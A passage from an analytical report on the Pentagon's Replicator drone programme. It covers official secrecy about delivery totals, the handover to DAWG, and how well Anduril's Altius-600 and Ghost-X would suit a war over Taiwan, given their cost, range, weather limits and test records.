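Some members of Congress also said they had struggled to get information. The Congressional Research Service was still reporting this in January 2026, apparently based on the same Politico article. After the article appeared, according to Hicks and Sherman, DIU's Kumar represented the unit at "several dozens" of briefings for committees, members and staff. In February 2024 the Pentagon also sent Congress a classified spending plan for the first group of systems. Both accounts can be true, because lawmakers who lacked information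 in 2023 may have learned a good deal in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether the briefings included delivery figures for each aircraft.

The first of the Pentagon's two main reasons for withholding details was China. Hicks and Sherman write that Chinese and Russian intelligence services try hard to steal information about new American weapons, and that Chinese state television ran a segment on Replicator within days of the launch. They publicised the goal and the timeline, which they thought would help deter China, and released details only after weighing the risks. People inside the Pentagon disagreed about how much to disclose, and DIU wanted to announce more systems than its superiors allowed.

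The second reason was the suppliers' security. Before naming a company, officials checked its defences against hacking and made sure it was using free protection from the National Security Agency. The Pentagon also needed formal rules on what to classify. DIU had never had the authority to write them, so another office had to, and the work lasted until spring 2024.

These reasons justify some of the secrecy. Chinese planners could use a list of unannounced weapons to decide which defences to build, and the locations of storage sites to choose targets. Details of radio links or software faults would help them jam the drones. The strike weapons and uncrewed vessels that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command listed as classified could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, so keeping them secret is understandable.

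The case for withholding the total number of deliveries is much weaker. By August 2025 the Pentagon had published the goal and the deadline and had named several of the aircraft. Mingus had given a planned quantity for the Switchblade 600 in an open hearing, and Pearson had given a rough count of deliveries. A single figure for all systems, released after the deadline, would mainly show whether the Pentagon had kept its promise, without revealing which systems had been delivered or where they were.

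Disclosing a low total might weaken deterrence by showing China how few drones the United States had, but the Pentagon created that risk by publicly announcing a target. If officials can advertise a deadline to impress an adversary and then classify the result, outsiders cannot tell whether the program succeeded.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the Altius-600 than for the Ghost-X. If China knew exactly how many Altius-600s the Marines had, it could work out how many strikes they could make before running out, so there is a fair argument for keeping that number secret. The Army has already announced its Ghost-X order, so saying how many of those drones arrived on time would reveal little of military value. The need to check suppliers' cyber defences is no longer a reason for secrecy about either drone, because the Pentagon named Anduril in November 2024.

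### The inspector general's review

A report by the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, might have settled some of this, but it is classified, and the office says no redacted version is available. In July 2024 the office announced that it would review how effectively DIU and the armed services had selected systems to meet INDOPACOM's needs (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2024). It issued the report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), on 2 September 2025, days after Replicator's deadline.

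The Congressional Research Service still described the review as ongoing in January 2026, four months after it had finished.

Even a full release might contain little about the Anduril drones. The title refers to Replicator 1.1, the first group of systems, while the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X belonged to Replicator 1.2. The stated aim was also to examine how officials chose the systems, not how many arrived. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, for a separate review, or it could legally require the Pentagon to report on Replicator. The Congressional Research Service lists both options.

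### The handover to DAWG

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the "entire Replicator portfolio" had moved from DIU to DAWG, which sits under US Special Operations Command. This was an overstatement, because Hegseth had already assigned Replicator 2, the counter-drone phase, to a separate task force in August. Some defence insiders worried that special operations forces would be less willing to share with the rest of the military what they developed. Others said DIU had always planned to hand Replicator over.

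Work on Replicator 1 continued under the new management. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of INDOPACOM, called it "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it in secure settings.

DAWG received $226 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*. It put only $1 billion in the regular defence budget and sought the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget laws. As of September 2026, Congress had not decided on the request, and Breaking Defense thought the reconciliation bill increasingly unlikely to pass. Without it, DAWG could expect at most the $1 billion, which would still be more than four times its 2026 budget and about as much as Replicator 1 was supposed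 to cost over two years.

Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, said he did not know whether he would get the full amount and feared losing momentum if he got nothing. He would not describe the programmes at stake, saying "all of our systems are all classified". The Pentagon has publicly named the Ghost-X and the Altius-600, so either Marks was speaking imprecisely or DAWG does not manage the two drones. It is plausible that DAWG does not manage them, since the Army and the Marine Corps sponsored them from the start. DAWG's budget therefore does not indicate future orders for either aircraft.

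The Air Force's October 2025 contract for the Altius-600 shows continuing demand for the aircraft, but it does not add to the number Replicator delivered by August 2025.

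## Whether the drones suit a war over Taiwan

Before Hicks launched Replicator, INDOPACOM, which would direct American forces if China invaded Taiwan, had asked DIU to speed up work on attritable drones. Hicks and Sherman say these drones were at the top of the command's list. China would fight that war from its own coast, with more ships, missiles and troops nearby than the United States could quickly match.

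The argument for cheap drones, as the Congressional Research Service explains it, is that China could cripple a force with a small number of hits if a few expensive ships and aircraft carried most of the force's firepower. Spreading the firepower over thousands of drones would give China far more targets to find and destroy, and each loss would matter less. China may also have to fire interceptor missiles that cost more than the drones they shoot down. Pentagon officials say the drones would supplement ships and aircraft, not replace them.

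The officials took this lesson partly from Ukraine, which by one estimate has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. At that rate, the 2,500 to 3,000 systems in Replicator's reported plan would last little more than a week. The comparison is rough because many of Ukraine's drones are much simpler. Still, it suggests that Replicator could help slow an invasion in its first days but could not sustain a long war.

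### The "hellscape"

In June 2024, Admiral Paparo, INDOPACOM's commander, told the Washington Post that as soon as a Chinese fleet started across the Taiwan Strait, American forces would flood the area with thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The drones would give Taiwan, the United States and their partners time to assemble a full response. The Taipei Times quotes him as wanting "an unmanned hellscape using a number of classified capabilities". Since the capabilities are classified, outsiders can't tell whether either Anduril drone is part of the plan.

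Chinese officials and commentators close to the military have mocked the hellscape and Replicator as unrealistic, according to a study presented by Erickson (2026), though some people in the defence industry were less dismissive. The study suggests that the Chinese authorities may find the idea disquieting but doubt that the United States can carry it out. Replicator's delivery record partly supports that doubt.

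*Hellscape for Taiwan*, by Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a version for Taiwan's own forces, with four layers of defence. The outermost layer would be about 25 to 50 miles (40 to 80 kilometres) off the coast, according to California Insider. Waves of long-range attack drones, decoys and uncrewed vessels would thin out the invading fleet there, supported by anti-ship cruise missiles. The Defense Post adds that the drones would have to keep working while China jammed GPS and radio links.

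### A worked cost exchange

Neither the Marine Corps' price for the Altius-600 nor the price of a Chinese interceptor is public, so the following example is only an illustration. The best available price for the drone comes from Taiwan's contract. Central News Agency (2024) reported that Taiwan would pay NT$3.53 billion for 291 armed Altius 600M-Vs, or about $380,000 each at the article's exchange rate. For the interceptor, *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) mentions "multimillion-dollar missiles" that defenders have needed to shoot down cheap ones. The lowest price that fits this description is $2 million.

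At $380,000 each, ten Altius drones would cost $3.8 million. If China fired one $2 million interceptor at each, it would spend $20 million, or just over five dollars for every dollar spent on the drones. That advantage disappears if China can stop a drone for less than $380,000, which it could probably do with guns or jammers.

Jamming also raises the cost of each successful attack. Chomsky writes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to Anduril, jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent early in the war in Ukraine. At those rates, each hit by a $380,000 drone would cost $2.5 million to $3.8 million.

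China would willingly spend $2 million on interceptors to save a troop ship, even from a much cheaper drone. But a warship carries a limited number of interceptors, and each one its crew fires at an Altius is unavailable against an anti-ship missile. Cheap drones would therefore be most useful alongside larger missiles, as Pettyjohn and Campbell propose.

### What each drone could reach

The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide. The table assumes the Altius-600's advertised one-way range of 444 kilometres, still air and a speed of 60 knots (111 kilometres an hour). It uses the extended range of 25 kilometres for the Ghost-X. The armed Altius may have a shorter range.

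| Launch point | Altius-600 | Ghost-X |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's west coast | The whole Strait, with about 2.4 hours left to circle at the far side | The nearest 25 km of water |
| Yonaguni, a Japanese island about 110 km east of Taiwan | The middle of the Strait, with about an hour left to circle | Nothing near Taiwan |
| Okinawa, more than 600 km from Taipei | Nothing in the Strait | Nothing near Taiwan |
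| A ship | The Strait, from up to 444 km away | Water within 25 km of the ship |
| An aircraft | The Strait, from up to 444 km away | Not designed for air launch |

From Taiwan, an Altius could reach the outer edge of the CNAS defence, 80 kilometres offshore, in about 43 minutes and then circle for more than three hours. Army Recognition describes small teams spread along the coast that fire a salvo and move before China can shoot back.

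American forces would have to get their drones within range of the Taiwan Strait before the fighting started. A fleet moving at 15 knots would cross the Strait in about six and a half hours, which would leave little time to fly in drones, crews and launch tubes while China attacked airfields and ports. USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024) noted that drones already on Taiwan would avoid this problem. The Japanese island of Yonaguni is also close enough, but the United States would need Japan's consent, and a drone flying directly to the Strait would have to cross Taiwan's central mountains.

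Launching an Altius from an aircraft avoids the need for a base on Taiwan, but American crews would still have to operate from bases hundreds of miles away. *US Needs Longer-Range Drones for Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (Saballa, 2024) describes this disadvantage. An Altius released at its maximum range would take four hours to arrive. By then, a ship moving at 15 knots could be 110 kilometres from its last known position, and the drone would have no energy left to search for it. The launching aircraft would have to come much closer, where Chinese fighters and missiles could reach it. A C-130 transport would be very vulnerable there, though using the uncrewed XQ-58A instead would at least put no crew at risk.

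A ship faces the same trade-off and is slower to escape. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that an American carrier group would depend on distant bases. Smaller vessels could carry Altius drones, but they too would have to be within a few hundred kilometres of the Strait when China attacked.

The Altius-600M's small warhead also limits it. SMG Conferences gives a maximum payload of 3 kilograms (6.6 pounds), and a warhead that size is very unlikely to sink a large warship. It could damage a radar or an exposed missile launcher, and it would be more dangerous to landing craft and small boats.

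### What a company's scout drone could do

From Taiwan, the Ghost-X could cover at most 14 percent of the Strait's width, and about 7 percent at its baseline range of 12 kilometres. It couldn't reach the inner edge of the outer CNAS layer. A company of soldiers could use it to watch a landing beach, follow boats over the last few kilometres and pass targets to artillery or loitering munitions.

Spotting targets for artillery would be useful, because drones that do this have helped both sides in Ukraine stop large armoured attacks. But the Institute for the Study of War (2026) judges that artillery guided by drones would probably not be enough to stop China's mechanised forces on Taiwan, partly because Taiwan's best guns may be vulnerable. The Ghost-X would also need friendly troops close to the beach, and American units could bring it to Taiwan only if they were deployed there.

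The Ghost-X makes sense as equipment for an infantry company. In a war over Taiwan, it could help American units outside the Taiwan Strait, for example by watching the approaches to a missile battery or an airfield on a Japanese or Philippine island. But it is poorly suited to the "hellscape," the plan to fill the Strait with drones.

### Wind, rain and cold

The Congressional Research Service has questioned whether Replicator's drones have enough range for the Pacific and can withstand its weather. It pointed to the inspector general's classified review for answers.

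Wind would seriously hamper an aircraft as slow as the Altius. A steady 30-knot headwind would halve its speed over the sea to 30 knots and its range to 222 kilometres. It could still cross the Strait from Taiwan, but it would have much less time to search. Low cloud and heavy rain would also make ships harder to find with either drone's cameras.

Major Geoffrey Carmichael, a spokesman for the Army's 10th Mountain Division, said the Ghost-X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but needed improvement, "particularly power management in extreme cold" (Reuters investigation, *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, November 2025). Taiwan is subtropical, so wind, salt and rain matter more there than extreme cold, and Carmichael's comments do not cover them.

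### The Ghost's record

Anduril sent about 40 of its early Ghost drones to Ukraine soon after Russia's 2022 invasion, a source told Reuters. Four people said the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One of the four said Anduril had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a flight off course. Shannon Prior, an Anduril spokeswoman, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time.

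According to Prior, the first Ghost-Xs reached the front in December 2023, so the Ghosts flown there earlier were older models, and their failures don't show that the Ghost-X is easy to jam. Anduril says that the redesign fixed the problems and that the Ghost-X also met the standards in US government electronic warfare tests. Neither Prior's account nor Chomsky's includes the test results, so the company's assurances don't establish that the drone would work against China.

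The best-documented Ghost-X failure was a crash unrelated to jamming. In January 2025, during an Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, one of the drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. Reuters verified a video of the crash. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it, after which soldiers used the aircraft successfully in the exercise.

The company also gave Chomsky's outlet figures for normal use. One brigade of the 10th Mountain Division flew the Ghost-X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, and 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours over a year. The brigade's flights averaged about half an hour, far short of the 75 to 90 minutes Anduril advertises, though crews may have landed once they had seen what they needed. Anduril also claimed that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without the drone, but that figure means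 little without a stated measure of effectiveness.

### The Altius's record

Reuters' most serious finding about the Altius came from tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025. A military aircraft released one to see whether it could fly and carry out surveillance, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to the ground in another test soon afterwards. Reuters took both accounts from an Air Force summary and did not say which version of the Altius was involved. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but would not discuss it further.

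The first failure matters for Taiwan because releasing the Altius from an aircraft is one of the few ways American forces could use it without already being on the island. However, two crashes don't establish a failure rate without the total number of similar flights. Reuters could not establish how many Altius tests had failed.

Prior called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. That figure does not give a failure rate either, because Prior did not say how many flights it covered or how many ended badly. 2,000 hours could mean about 500 four-hour flights or 4,000 half-hour flights.

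Anduril's broader defence is that engineers learn by pushing aircraft until they fail. It says more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year, and it described an Altius trial that they paused because of a software fault in the launch tube and completed two days later. Testing to failure is a reasonable way to develop an aircraft, but it is less reassuring when the company already calls the aircraft battle-ready, especially since the launch-tube example does not explain either crash.

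The evidence from combat is mixed. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, two sources told Reuters. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost communication, malfunctioned often and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anduril says the drones hit many Russian targets, and Luckey put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars.

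Britain gave a more favourable report on a later batch. In March 2025 it announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to supply Altius drones for use against Russia in the Black Sea. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had received them by November and "expressed their satisfaction". The Black Sea resembles the Taiwan Strait more closely than a land front does, and the later drones may have been better. But Britain had arranged the purchase and published no hit rate, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

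Neither report is enough to settle how the Altius would perform against China. The security service's decision is the more troubling evidence because the service had used the drone and gave up on it, and because the drone failed under the kind of jamming an invasion fleet would bring. Anduril may have fixed the fault since 2024, but it would need to show this in tests against strong jamming.

### Taiwan's own Altius drones

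Taiwan has bought the armed Altius separately from Replicator. In June 2024 the US government approved a sale of up to 291 Altius 600M-Vs for an estimated $300 million, including related equipment, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024). That is just over $1 million per drone, nearly three times the price in Taiwan's contract. The contract price is the better guide because it is what Taiwan agreed to pay, while the notice only estimated the cost of a possible purchase.

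Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense reported that the first batch arrived on 4 August 2025 (*Minister Koo Receives Palmer Luckey, Expresses Gratitude for New Equipment Delivery*, 2025). Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year, out of 291 approved. Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, expected the rest by the end of December. None of these drones counts towards Replicator's total, but they would already be in Taiwan if China invaded.

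In June 2026 Taiwan fired Altius-600Ms at targets at sea for the first time. Crews had the drones circle, search for a target and identify it, then waited for permission to attack, according to Army Recognition's *Taiwan's Altius 600M First Sea Strike Test* (2026). Taiwan's military reported that every shot hit. It held the drill off Yilan, on the northeast coast (SOFX, *Taiwan Altius-600M Scores Perfect Hit Rate in First Maritime Strike Test*, 2026), not in the Taiwan Strait.

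The perfect score is good evidence that Taiwanese crews can find and hit a target at sea in favourable conditions, but the number of shots was too small to show how often the drone normally hits. FTV News (2026) reported "more than a dozen rounds" during the exercise, but troops also fired other missiles, and it is unclear how many rounds were Altius drones. If there were 13, a drone that normally hits 80 percent of the time would have about a one-in-18 chance of a perfect score. If there were three, a drone that hits half the time would have a one-in-eight chance. Army Recognition also warned that a controlled test does not show how the drone would cope with jamming or air defences.

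Three months later, several types of attack drone joined Taiwan's precision-missile drills for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai touts drone integration during Taiwan live-fire drills* (2026). The drills combined drones with missiles, as Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend, but they provide no evidence specific to the Altius.

Taiwan may also buy the larger Altius-700M. In December 2025 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2025) issued a second notice, approving a possible $1.1 billion sale of armed Altius-700Ms and unarmed Altius-600s. The 700M's 33-pound warhead is five times the 600M's maximum payload, so it would be much more dangerous to landing ships. Its 100-mile (161-kilometre) range is slightly too short to cross the Strait but easily covers the 80 kilometres nearest Taiwan.
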